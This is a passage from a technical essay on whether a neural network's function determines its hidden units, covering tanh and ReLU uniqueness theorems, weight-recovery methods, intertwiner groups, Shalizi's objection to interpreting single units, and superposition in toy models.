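agrees with the original at −1, 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 4, the samples that passed. At x = −2 it outputs 1 instead of 0. One of its units has a different boundary from either original unit, and the other is active on the opposite side of x = 2.

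*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a closely related rank, the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. For a given set of inputs, this rank is called the batch functional dimension. In the example, it is five for the first set of samples. The network has seven parameters, and rescaling accounts for the other two. Tanh networks don't allow rescaling. Grohs and Trödler prove that, for almost any 2P + 1 samples, the rank is P for every shallow tanh network that meets Sussmann's conditions and less than P for every one that doesn't.

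Knowing the outputs throughout a region can rule out distant alternatives too. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give conditions under which two deep ReLU networks that agree on a region must have the same weights up to reordering and rescaling. The networks then also agree outside the region, but we can draw this conclusion about untested inputs only if the conditions hold.

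### Close functions with distant weights

Measured outputs are never perfectly precise, so we would like networks with close functions to have close weights, once we allow for symmetries. This property is known as inverse stability. It fails for a simple family of tanh networks with two units:

f(x) = (tanh((1 + ε)x) − tanh(x))/ε.

| ε | Outgoing weights | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 and −10 | 0.389 |
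| 0.01 | 100 and −100 | 0.417 |
| Limit as ε approaches 0 | None | 0.420 |

The functions for ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 never differ by more than about 0.03, yet the outgoing weights differ by a factor of ten. Both networks are irreducible, so Sussmann's theorem applies to each. Exact outputs would distinguish them, but measurements with an error of 0.05 might not.

As ε shrinks, the function approaches x(1 − tanh²(x)). No tanh network computes this limit exactly, because near a complex pole p of tanh the limit grows like 1/(x − p)², whereas a tanh network's function never grows faster than 1/(x − p). If we fit the limit with two tanh units, we could therefore keep reducing the error by making the outgoing weights larger and the units more alike.

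This makes it hard to judge the importance of a single unit. With ε = 0.01, the two units contribute about 76.58 and −76.16 to the output at x = 1. Deleting either one would change the output by more than 76, although the whole network outputs only 0.417.

Training can lead to networks of this kind. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes channels along which the training error falls extremely slowly. As training follows a channel, the outgoing weights of at least two units grow towards plus and minus infinity, and their incoming weights become equal. The channels run parallel to the lines of saddle points that Fukumizu and Amari found by splitting a unit in two. At the end of a channel, a pair of units acts as one ordinary unit plus a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function of the input by a factor that can switch it on or off. In the tanh example,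 the linear function is x and the factor is 1 − tanh²(x), which is close to zero when x is large. Stopping training earlier or later along a channel would give networks with similar functions but very different outgoing weights.

ReLU networks can also have close functions and distant weights. Consider a narrow spike made from three units:

n(ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1/n²) + ReLU(x − 2/n²)).

The spike is 1/n high, and its steepest slope is n. For n = 100, its height is only 0.01, so the function is close to zero everywhere, but any shallow ReLU network that computes it needs large weights to produce a slope of 100. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a similar result for networks of any depth, with any activation function used in practice and at least three units in the first hidden layer. For every such architecture, there are sequences of networks whose functions approach zero while the parameters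 needed to compute them grow without bound.

*How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation* (2019) proposes comparing slopes as well as outputs. It measures the distance between two functions with a Sobolev norm, which here is the larger of the maximum difference in output and the maximum difference in gradient. By this measure, the distance between the spike and the zero function is at least 100 when n = 100. According to Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, the 2019 paper proves inverse stability in this norm for shallow ReLU networks without biases, under a few conditions on the weights. Comparing slopes doesn't help with the tanh example, because the slopes of those functions converge too. At x = 0, the slope is 1 for every ε.

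Tanh networks with close functions must also have close weights, up to reordering and sign flips, if we limit the size of the weights and keep the networks at least some fixed distance from every redundant network. The set of such networks is compact, so any sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a network in the set. If close functions could still have distant weights, we could take pairs of networks whose functions get ever closer while their weights stay apart, even after reordering and sign flips. In the limit, we would have two irreducible networks with the same function but different weights, which contradicts Sussmann's theorem. This argument doesn't apply to the networks in the tanh example because their outgoing weights grow without limit.

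Grohs and Trödler use the same restriction to bound the error from finite samples. They prove that for almost any 2P + 1 inputs, there is a positive number δ such that the largest difference between two networks on those inputs is at least δ times their largest difference anywhere in a chosen bounded region. If the measurements are accurate to within 0.001 and a fitted network matches them to within 0.001, its function is within 0.002/δ of the true one in that region. But δ depends on the inputs and the allowed weights, and it may be tiny. If δ were 0.01, the result would guarantee only that the fitted function is within 0.2 of the true one.

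### Recovering weights from outputs

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, recovered weights by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. Their method finds the first hidden layer as follows:

1. Query the network along long line segments and look for changes in slope. Subdividing the segments wherever the slope changes locates the bends.
2. Search along many short segments around each bend for more bends, and fit a hyperplane through them.
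3. Check whether the function also bends at distant points on the hyperplane. If it does, the hyperplane is the boundary of a unit in the first layer. Boundaries of units in later layers generally change direction where they cross those of earlier units.

For the earlier example 2ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), a search along the line x₂ = −3 finds bends at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 3. Searching around (3, −3) would then find other bends, such as (3.1, −3.1), which show that one unit's boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 0. This hyperplane gives the unit's incoming weights and bias up to a common factor, which may be negative, so a later step has to determine the unit's orientation.

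Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. They succeeded with both trained and untrained networks. The theorem of Xia and Xu doesn't contradict this, because in Rolnick and Körding's method each query can depend on the answers to earlier ones, so the search can concentrate on the places where the function bends.

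Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) developed *Expand-and-Cluster*, a method that works for many activation functions and doesn't require choosing inputs adaptively. They train several wider networks, the students, to reproduce the outputs of the unknown network, the teacher. Then they compare the incoming weights of all the students' hidden units. Every student must contain copies of the teacher's units, so these recur across students, whereas spare units differ. The method keeps the recurring units, merges the copies and adjusts the resulting network to fit the data.

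For ReLU, softplus and similar activations, the method recovers the incoming weights only up to sign, because spare units can compensate for reversing a needed one. The recovered units therefore have the right boundaries but may be active on the wrong sides. The method corrects for any reversed units by adding a linear function of the input to the output.

Martinelli and colleagues first tested the method on 150 artificial teachers with 2 to 32 inputs and 2, 4 or 8 hidden units. The activation function was softplus(x) + sigmoid(4x), which has no sign-flip symmetry. They made the task difficult by giving many of the units parallel boundaries. Using students four times as wide as the teacher, they recovered 118 of the 150 teachers with an error of at most 10^(−14). Of these 118 recovered networks, 111 had exactly the right number of units and the other seven had at most four extra. They succeeded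 less often when the teacher had many hidden units relative to its number of inputs.

Recovery depended on the width of the students. For one teacher with four inputs and four units, none of 20 students with four units reached zero error, but the method recovered the teacher exactly from students with eight or more. The four-unit students failed because training did not find the right weights, not because they lacked data. They had 30,000 training examples, while a network of this size has 25 parameters, so by Grohs and Trödler's count 51 generic inputs would determine its function. Grohs and Trödler prove that two standard training methods converge to the correct weights of a tanh network from exact data, but only if training starts close enough to those weights.

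Martinelli and colleagues also recovered 15 shallow networks that they had trained to classify small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) or objects and animals (CIFAR10). These are some of the results:

| Data | Activation | Original units | Recovered units, as a multiple | Typical angular error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Tanh | 128 | 1.04 | 0.9° |
| MNIST | ReLU | 64 | 1.12 | 1.7° |
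| FashionMNIST | Softplus | 64 | 1.28 | 3.1° |
| CIFAR10 | Softplus | 64 | 1.06 | 9.6° |
| CIFAR10 | ReLU | 64 | 1.92 | 4.0° |

The last column converts the average cosine distance between the original and recovered incoming weights into an angle. For 10 of the 15 networks, the recovered version had at most 10% more units than the original. But the recovered version of the ReLU network trained on CIFAR10 had nearly twice as many units as the original, so someone who didn't know the original would have had trouble telling which of those units it contained.

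For a 64-unit teacher trained on digits, the method worked about as well when the students learned from the teacher's outputs on pictures of clothing instead of digits. However, the method needs the teacher's numerical outputs, such as the probability of each class, not just the most likely class. Martinelli and colleagues say their results are limited to small networks, mainly because training larger students to a low enough error takes too much computation.

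### Comparing units across training runs

In these experiments, the students were all trained to imitate a network they could match. But networks trained on ordinary data from different initial weights usually compute slightly different functions, and no uniqueness theorem guarantees that their units correspond.

One way to compare such networks is to average their weights. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the training error stays low at every point on the straight line between their weights. Differences in the order of the hidden units can hide this property. Suppose one network computes tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂) and another has the same two units in the opposite order. Averaging their weights gives two copies of tanh((x₁ + x₂)/2). At the input (2, 0), the original networks output about 0.96, but the averaged one outputs about 1.52. If we first reorder the second network's units to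 match the first's, averaging changes nothing. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* recounts the conjecture that independently trained networks can often be connected this way after reordering, which experiments have supported in many settings.

This kind of connectivity is limited evidence that two networks have matching units. Low error along the line shows that the networks between the endpoints perform well on the data, but they can still compute different functions or have different hidden values.

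Some researchers have tried to make reordering unnecessary by giving each unit a different fixed structure, for example by holding some of its weights constant. If units are no longer interchangeable, each might learn the same role in every training run. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* calls this property neuron identifiability and shows that it depends on the data as well as the architecture.

Suppose unit 1 receives only x₁ and unit 2 receives only x₂. Over all possible inputs, the two units can't exchange roles. But if x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, each unit can compute anything the other can, so the data don't determine which unit learns which role. Similarly, in real images, a unit that doesn't receive a certain pixel may be able to reconstruct that pixel's value from correlated pixels.

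A preference for small weights can settle the matter even when both units are capable of both roles. Suppose x₂ is always one tenth of x₁, and the network needs to compute tanh(x₁) and tanh(3x₁) on the data. There are two possible assignments:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum of squared incoming weights |
|---|---|---|
| tanh(x₁) | tanh(30x₂) | 901 |
| tanh(3x₁) | tanh(10x₂) | 109 |

A penalty on large weights favors the second assignment, so different training runs may consistently produce it. If x₁ and x₂ were equal, both assignments would have a total of 10, and the penalty would favor neither.

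Finding the same unit in every run therefore does not show that the data require it. On these data, x₁ = 10x₂, so tanh(3x₁) and tanh(30x₂) have the same values, and the preference for small weights explains why training would produce tanh(3x₁). The two units would give different outputs for any input where x₁ ≠ 10x₂.

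## Does uniqueness justify reading a single unit as a feature?

Someone who interprets a trained network can usually read its weights directly and doesn't need a theorem to recover them. But a uniqueness theorem might still help, by showing that a description such as "unit 37 detects faces" doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice among equivalent networks. The argument has four steps:

1. The function determines the hidden units up to symmetry.
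2. The symmetries reorder, negate or rescale units but never mix them.
3. Which quantities the single units compute is therefore a fact about the function, not a choice of coordinates.
4. We may read a quantity that the function determines in this way as a feature.

The theorems establish the first two steps for irreducible tanh networks and for generic ReLU networks. The third step seems to follow from them, but the fourth does not, because the first three do not involve a definition of a feature.

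### How researchers have used the argument

Papers on uniqueness often mention interpretation as a motive without giving all four steps. Usevich and colleagues call identifiability "a key property for ensuring interpretability". They reason that whatever determines a network's parameters also determines its hidden representations, which covers the first three steps, and they cite other work for the link to interpretability.

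Bona-Pellissier and colleagues write in their abstract that recovering the parameters "guarantees" that a user can interpret the features in the hidden layers, but in the body of the paper they write only that interpreting a layer is "more meaningful" if its parameters are unique up to reordering and rescaling. Their theorem supports only the weaker claim, because two networks could have matching weights even if none of their units responded to anything we could name.

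### Intertwiner groups

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, come closest to making the whole argument. They study transformations of a hidden layer that the next layer can undo. Let z be the list of the units' weighted sums, w_i·x + b_i, before the activation function acts on them. An invertible matrix A belongs to the intertwiner group of σ if there is another invertible matrix B such that

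σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

We can then multiply the incoming weights and hidden biases by A, and the outgoing weights by B⁻¹, without changing the network's function.

For two ReLU units, A = [0 1; 2 0] is in the group. It maps (z₁, z₂) to (z₂, 2z₁), and applying the ReLU gives (ReLU(z₂), 2ReLU(z₁)), so B equals A. The matrix R = [1 −1; 1 1], which mixed the units of the linear network, is not in the group. ReLU(Rz) is (1, 1) at z = (1, 0) and (0, 1) at z = (0, 1). Since B is linear, it would have to give their sum, (1, 2), at z = (1, 1), but ReLU(Rz) is (0, 2) there.

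Godfrey and colleagues compute the group for several activation functions:

| Activation | Matrices A in the group | Matching B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | All invertible matrices | A |
| Logistic | Reorderings | A |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Reorderings with positive rescaling | A |
| Gaussian | Reorderings with sign changes | A without its minus signs |
| Power, t^r | Reorderings with any nonzero rescaling | A with each entry raised to the power r |

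They prove that only a linear activation function allows mixing in this sense, as long as the function is differentiable except at finitely many points. Suppose a new unit computed σ(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂), with a₁ and a₂ both nonzero. Differentiating the equation for this unit with respect to z₁ gives

a₁σ′(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂) = b₁σ′(z₁),

where b₁ is an entry of B. If we hold z₁ fixed and vary z₂, the right side stays the same. The left side changes, because the slope of a nonlinear function isn't constant.

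This result covers σ(t) = t², even though we can rotate some quadratic units without changing the network's function. The group contains only transformations that work whatever the outgoing weights are, whereas the rotation that preserves x₁² + x₂² works because the two outgoing weights are equal. The group also leaves out the logistic sign flip, which requires a change in the output bias, and the reversal of ReLU units, which requires special weights. The group therefore describes the symmetries that every network has because of its activation function, but we need the uniqueness theorems to show when a particular network has no others.

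### Rotating the layers of trained networks

In one test of their ideas, Godfrey and colleagues took a five-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR10, multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a random matrix, froze the network through that layer and retrained the later layers. The classifier lost much less accuracy when the matrix only reordered and positively rescaled the units than when it rotated them.

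Another experiment used network dissection, which compares each unit's activity with a list of human visual concepts and counts the units that match one. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the count fell as the researchers rotated the layer away from its original units. Rotation did not lower the count in a version trained without the ReLU at the end of that layer, and it raised the count in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function there.

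Godfrey and colleagues "speculate" in their abstract that intertwiner groups may justify interpreting single units in ReLU networks, and add that the justification holds only for layers with certain activation functions. The experiment suggests that an activation function encourages single units to match concepts. However, the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer matching units, so their counts could not fall as far. The intertwiner group can't explain why any unit matches a concept, because it depends only on the activation function and training doesn't change it.

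### Shalizi's argument against interpreting units

In *Symmetries of Neural Networks*, Shalizi says that this claim about interpretation sounds "exactly backwards" to him, though he needs to think again in light of the findings. He argues that if neural networks have something like the rotation problem, we shouldn't read a particular unit as representing a particular feature, even if inputs with that feature strongly activate it. He learned in the early 1990s that neural networks spread their representations over many units. Interpreting single units reminds him of the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

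He also offers a milder version. We might say that unit 37 represents the face of Nonna Anna, but completely equivalent networks exist in which no single unit does. This network then represents her face with a single unit only by luck, depending on where training started.

Both versions assume that such equivalent networks exist. Shalizi expects the equivalent weights to form many copies of one continuous set, but he calls this "a hunch, not a result". We can check it against the networks in the earlier sections:

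| Network | Must an equivalent network have a counterpart to unit 37? |
|---|---|
| Linear | No |
| Quadratic, with one output and equal outgoing weights | No |
| Irreducible tanh | Yes, up to sign |
| Generic ReLU, with no spare units | Yes, up to scale |
| ReLU, with spare units | Only a unit with the same boundary |

The last row assumes that the function bends at unit 37's boundary. For such a case, *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* gives an example in which three units replace one:

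ReLU(2x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x) + ReLU(−2x) + 1.

Suppose x measures how far the evidence for Nonna Anna's face exceeds a threshold. The original unit is zero below the threshold and grows with the evidence above it. None of the three new units does this:

| x | Original unit | Three new units |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | (0, 3, 2) |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | (0, 0.6, 0) |
| 1 | 2 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 4 | (3, 0, 0) |

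The third new unit still switches at the threshold, so we can tell from it whether the evidence is strong enough. But it is zero whenever the evidence exceeds the threshold, so we can't tell from it by how much. The other two units switch at x = ½, and we could have chosen any other point for them.

Shalizi's milder argument therefore works for linear networks, for some quadratic networks and partly for ReLU networks with spare units. It fails for irreducible tanh networks, whose equivalent versions are isolated points instead of the continuous set Shalizi expected.

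### Luck between training runs

Even in a tanh network, which units appear may still depend on the luck of the training run. The uniqueness theorems don't apply to runs that produce different functions, so whether unit 37 would appear again in another run has to be tested by experiment.

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* reports that independent runs often learn essentially the same features in a layer, with the units mainly in a different order. Godfrey and colleagues found a weaker match. They trained a layer to connect the early layers of one CIFAR10 classifier to the later layers of another. Across 32 pairs, a connecting layer that could mix units freely came close to the original accuracy of about 91%. One that could only reorder and positively rescale units did noticeably worse, although it came within 10% of the original accuracy at all but one of the layers where they tried joining the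 classifiers.

This gap isn't just due to the restricted layer having fewer parameters; some connecting layers that mixed units in a very limited way had more parameters but performed worse. One-to-one matches between units therefore seem to account for much, but not all, of the similarity between the classifiers.

### Descriptions that survive the symmetries

The argument from uniqueness treats sign flips and rescaling as harmless because they do not mix units. They can still change whether a description of a unit is true, as we saw for a tanh unit that was positive only for pictures of dogs. The following table extends this example to ReLU units and shows which descriptions remain true in every equivalent network:

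| Description | After ReLU rescaling | After a tanh sign flip | After ReLU reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hyperplane w·x + b = 0 separates dogs from other pictures | True | True | True |
| The unit is positive for dogs | True | False | False |
| The unit adds 2 to the output for this dog | True | True | False |
| The unit has a higher value than unit 12 for this dog | May be false | May be false | May be false |

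Only the first description still holds after all three changes. "The unit fires for dogs" is a description of the second kind, so whether it holds depends on which of the equivalent networks we have.

Experiments that delete a unit can have the same problem. Suppose a network classifies a picture as a dog when its output, 4s(z) − 2, is positive, where s is the logistic function and z is a weighted sum of the inputs. Flipping the unit gives the equivalent network 2 − 4s(−z). If we delete the unit, the first network always outputs −2 and classifies no picture as a dog, while the second always outputs 2 and classifies every picture as a dog.

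We can avoid this by replacing the unit's value with its average over the data instead of with zero. If s(z) averages 0.3, then s(−z) averages 0.7, and both networks output −0.8 after the replacement.

A defender of the argument can accept these points and use only descriptions that the symmetries leave unchanged. This loses very little for tanh units but more for reversible ReLU units, because reversing a ReLU unit changes the information in the hidden layer.

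### One function at two depths

The first step of the argument holds only within a chosen class of networks. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* makes this explicit by defining identification relative to both a class of networks and a set of inputs. It gives the following example of a function that ReLU networks can compute with either one or two hidden layers:

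ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)).

Each network has two hidden units, but in the network on the right one unit feeds into the other:

| x | Hidden values, one layer | Hidden values, two layers | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, 0) | 2, then 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 0, then 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | 0, then 1 | 1 |

The last unit in the deeper network computes x, limited to the range from 0 to 1. No hidden unit in a shallow ReLU network can compute this, because this function's graph has two bends and a single ReLU unit's graph has at most one. Someone interpreting the deeper network might call this unit's output a feature, but they would not find it in any hidden unit of the shallow network.

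The set of inputs matters too. If x always lies between 0 and 1, the inner unit ReLU(1 − x) never switches off, so it acts as a linear unit. The paper calls the example "pseudo-deep" on this interval because the extra layer adds no nonlinearity there. If x can be any real number, the inner unit switches off when x is above 1.

One could reply that a network of another depth is irrelevant because we know the architecture of the network we are interpreting. This is a reasonable reply to Shalizi, whose rotation problem also concerns networks that share an architecture. But it changes the third step of the argument, because the function then determines the units only given the architecture.

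Depth matters less for tanh networks, because the uniqueness result of Vlačić and Bölcskei covers tanh networks of any architecture. But the units still depend on the choice of activation function. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues note that an absolute-value unit equals the sum of two ReLU units, so the same computation counts as one unit in one class of networks and two in another.

### Are mixtures any less determined?

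If the function determines h₁ and h₂, it also determines h₁ + h₂. In an irreducible tanh network, the function determines the units h₁ and h₂ up to order and sign, and it determines the mixtures h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂ up to order and sign too. For example, flipping the sign of h₁ turns each mixture into the negative of the other. Uniqueness therefore doesn't support the third step, which treats the units as facts about the function and mixtures of them as choices of coordinates.

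Godfrey and colleagues prove a result that partly answers this question for ReLU networks. If every reordering and positive rescaling of the hidden units maps a finite set of directions in the hidden layer onto itself, then each direction in the set lies along a single unit's axis. The direction (1, 1), for instance, becomes (2, 1) when we double the first unit's value and (3, 1) when we triple it, and a finite set can't contain all the directions that rescaling produces. We therefore can't pick out an equal mixture of two ReLU units without first choosing their scales.

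This reply doesn't work for tanh units, which we can't rescale without changing the function. Reorderings and sign flips map the axes of a square onto each other, and they do the same to its diagonals. Even for ReLU units, the mixture a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ doesn't depend on the scales, because rescaling a unit changes its outgoing weight to compensate. The output depends on the units only through such sums, so these mixtures affect it directly.

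The units are still special in one respect. Each unit applies the activation function to a weighted sum of the inputs, and in an irreducible tanh network no mixture of two units can be written in this form. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a basis "privileged" when something about the architecture, such as an activation function, makes the axes of the units special. They consider this a minimal condition for asking whether a single unit is interpretable, but stress that it doesn't guarantee features will line up with units.

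### Unique units can be mixtures of concepts

Elhage and colleagues remark that features also seem to be identifiable. "Cat" and "car" look like two features, whereas cat + car and cat − car look like mixtures of features. But the units that a uniqueness theorem identifies may be the mixtures. Let x₁ measure the evidence for a cat in a picture and x₂ the evidence for a car, and consider

f(x) = tanh(x₁ + x₂) + tanh(x₁ − x₂).

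This network is irreducible, so its function determines both units up to order and sign. Every tanh network that computes f, however wide, must contain these two units. Uniqueness makes interpretation harder here, because it rules out an equivalent two-unit tanh network with one unit for cats and another for cars. It applies equally to units that respond to a single concept and units that respond to an odd combination of concepts.

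The question is difficult partly because "feature" has two meanings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers sometimes use the word for an internal part of a network, such as a unit or a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal part the vehicle of a representation and the property its content. We can use a uniqueness theorem to determine which units are available as vehicles, but not what their content is.

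### Features as human concepts

Elhage and colleagues object to defining features as human concepts present in the input, because this would exclude properties we don't yet understand, such as a chemical structure that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, might have discovered.

With this definition, the fourth step of the argument fails, because neither unit of f corresponds to "cat" or "car", although both are unique. The same function could also belong to a network in which x₁ is a temperature and x₂ is a price. The units would be just as unique but have nothing to do with cats. The function relates numbers to numbers, so we need other information to know what the numbers measure.

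A theorem that determines all of a unit's values wouldn't settle which concept the unit represents. That may be unclear even if we know what the inputs measure. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation about cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers have proposed several answers, based on the representation's relationship with inputs, behavior, training examples or other representations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give a practical example in *Position*, where sentiment and topic always change together in the data, so we can't test whether a network represents one separately from the other.

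### Features by causal role

Another approach defines features by what they do inside the network. In an example from *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a part of a network represents addition if it is active every time the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve common addition problems that it could solve before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in a network's activity that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, but cautions that such a structure may be only one of several representations of the same concept.

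Irreducibility meets part of these definitions. Deleting a unit from an irreducible network always changes its function, since otherwise a smaller network could compute the same function. But this doesn't establish what the unit does. When the picture shows a car and gives no evidence for or against a cat, say x = (0, 2), the two units of f contribute about 0.96 and −0.96, so the output is zero. Deleting the first unit changes the output to −0.96. The first unit could be detecting cars, or it could be cancelling the second unit's response to cars.

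In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role, and recommend looking for predictions that distinguish the possible roles. If the first unit detected only cars, its value should be near zero at (2, 0), where there is evidence for a cat but not for a car. But its value there is 0.96 again, so the unit isn't a car detector. We learned this from its response to particular inputs, not from its uniqueness.

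Deletion is harder to interpret in brains and deeper networks. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region immediately disrupted the birds' song, but permanently damaging it had only a passing effect. The silencing had also disturbed other circuits. In deeper networks, later components can partly compensate for a missing one. This can't happen in a shallow network, where deleting a unit doesn't change the other units' values.

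### Features as units of computation

We could instead define a feature by its place in the computation, whether or not it matches a human concept. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as any subspace of a layer's activity, possibly after a change of coordinates. Any single unit then counts as a feature, but so does any mixture of units, and neither has to be unique. They treat whether a feature is meaningful as a separate question that requires further evidence.

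Elhage and colleagues had a more demanding definition in mind for their own paper: a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a unit to. They admit that this is slightly circular. The definition resembles the result that every tanh network that computes f must contain the same two units, but that result holds the function fixed, while the definition lets the function change as networks get larger. A larger network trained on the same pictures might compute a better function than f and have separate units for cats and cars. Cats and cars would then be features by this definition, but cat + car and cat − car might not be.

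We could make the fourth step true by defining a feature as whatever a unit in an irreducible network computes. But calling unit 37 a feature would then mean only that the network couldn't compute the same function without that unit.

Uniqueness also doesn't show that single units are the right parts to study. Williams and colleagues criticize the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. They argue that different decompositions may suit different purposes, such as controlling a network's output or detecting deception. A uniqueness theorem gives a single decomposition of an irreducible tanh network only after we have decided that the parts must be tanh units. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues describe identifiability in general as a matter of what we can reliably recover from the evidence, not of what entities exist.

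Uniqueness doesn't depend on training. If we draw the weights of a shallow tanh network at random from a continuous distribution, the network is irreducible with probability one, so its function determines every unit up to order and sign. Its units are as unique as those of a trained network, although it has learned nothing. For an irreducible tanh network, uniqueness does answer Shalizi's objection that an equivalent network might have no counterpart to unit 37, but it isn't evidence that unit 37 represents a face.

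## Evidence on whether single units carry features

Researchers have to test hidden units in trained networks to find out what they represent, and the results are mixed. In several image classifiers, single units match human concepts better than random mixtures of units do. But training can pack several unrelated features into the same units, even when the network's function determines those units.

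### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied this packing, which they call superposition, in networks that compress a list of features and then try to recover it. Each feature x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), so x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to the more important features.

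Without the ReLU, a network with two hidden dimensions does best by keeping only the two most important features. With the ReLU, the number of features it keeps depends on how sparse they are. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on five features that were usually active, the networks again kept only two, at right angles to each other. At 80% sparsity, they kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

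Two features stored in opposite directions need only one hidden dimension. If h = x₁ − x₂, the outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover whichever feature is active. But if both features equal 1, h is zero and the network recovers neither. The scheme works only when the two features rarely occur together.

The pentagon also needs a negative bias. Neighboring directions are 72° apart, so an active feature produces some activity along its two neighbors. This unwanted contribution is called interference. The other two directions are 144° away, where the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. To remove the positive interference too, we can give each column of W a length of about 1.203 and set each bias to −0.447. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the network then recovers it exactly:

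| Output | Before adding the bias | After adding the bias | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.447 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | −1.171 | −1.618 | 0 |

The bias also removes weak signals. If feature 1 has a value of 0.5, the network outputs only 0.276, and it outputs zero for any value below about 0.309.

Two active features can cause a worse error. If features 1 and 3 both equal 1, their hidden vectors add to one pointing exactly along feature 2. The network then outputs 0.447 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for the two that are present. About 8% of inputs have two or more active features at 90% sparsity, compared with about 81% at 50% sparsity.

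No activation function acts on h, so this network has the same rotation problem as a linear network. For any orthogonal matrix O, replacing W with OW leaves WᵀW unchanged. If the first hidden axis lies along feature 1, rotating the hidden layer by 72° can align that axis with feature 5 instead without changing any output, so what the first hidden unit represents is arbitrary.

The function doesn't determine this network's hidden units, but it does determine the shape of the pentagon, and so how the features are arranged. Each output is a single ReLU of a weighted sum of the inputs, so we can recover its weights, which form one row of WᵀW. Together the rows give the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them. In the tanh network with the units "cat + car" and "cat − car", by contrast, the function determined the units, but they were mixtures of features.

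### One unit, two jobs

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, so units that switch on and off cannot be freely rotated. With ten features and five units, each unit represented a single feature when features were active at least half the time. When features were active at most 4% of the time, each feature corresponded to a pair of units. Five units form ten pairs, so if every feature has its own pair, each unit helps represent four features.

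This task doesn't require a hidden ReLU, because the network only has to reproduce its input. When Elhage and colleagues added hidden biases, training made the biases positive, which made the units behave linearly. As we saw with always-on units, linear units can be mixed without changing the network's function.

"Toy Models of Superposition" trained a network to compute the absolute value of each feature, a task that needs the ReLU. Each feature takes two units, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 100 features would need 200 units, but the network had only 40. With dense data, each unit served one feature. As the features became sparser, more units served several, and when features were active only 0.1% of the time, every unit served several.

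In one trained network, they found units that combined two features with unequal weights, along with other units that canceled the resulting interference. A simplified version has the hidden units

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁)

and the outputs

y₁ = ½h₁ and y₂ = 2h₁ − 4h₂.

These units handle positive values of x₁ and negative values of x₂. Other units would handle the opposite signs.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
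|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

The outputs are close to |x₁| and |x₂|, with an error of 0.25 in y₁ whenever x₂ is −1. The units have different boundaries and their outgoing weight vectors are linearly independent, so the results for ReLU networks imply that the function determines both units up to order and scale. But h₁ helps compute the absolute values of two unrelated features, so no single feature describes it.

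We could easily miss this if we looked only at the inputs for which h₁ is largest. If one feature is active at a time and its size is at most 1, every value of h₁ above 0.5 comes from x₁. Elhage and colleagues point out that neurons in language models often seem to have one meaning at their highest values and others at lower ones.

### Why the strongest inputs can mislead

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined how researchers score descriptions of units. They give the example of a unit that is active for pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Three possible scores are:

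| Description | Active pictures that fit it | Fitting pictures that are active | Overlap divided by union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

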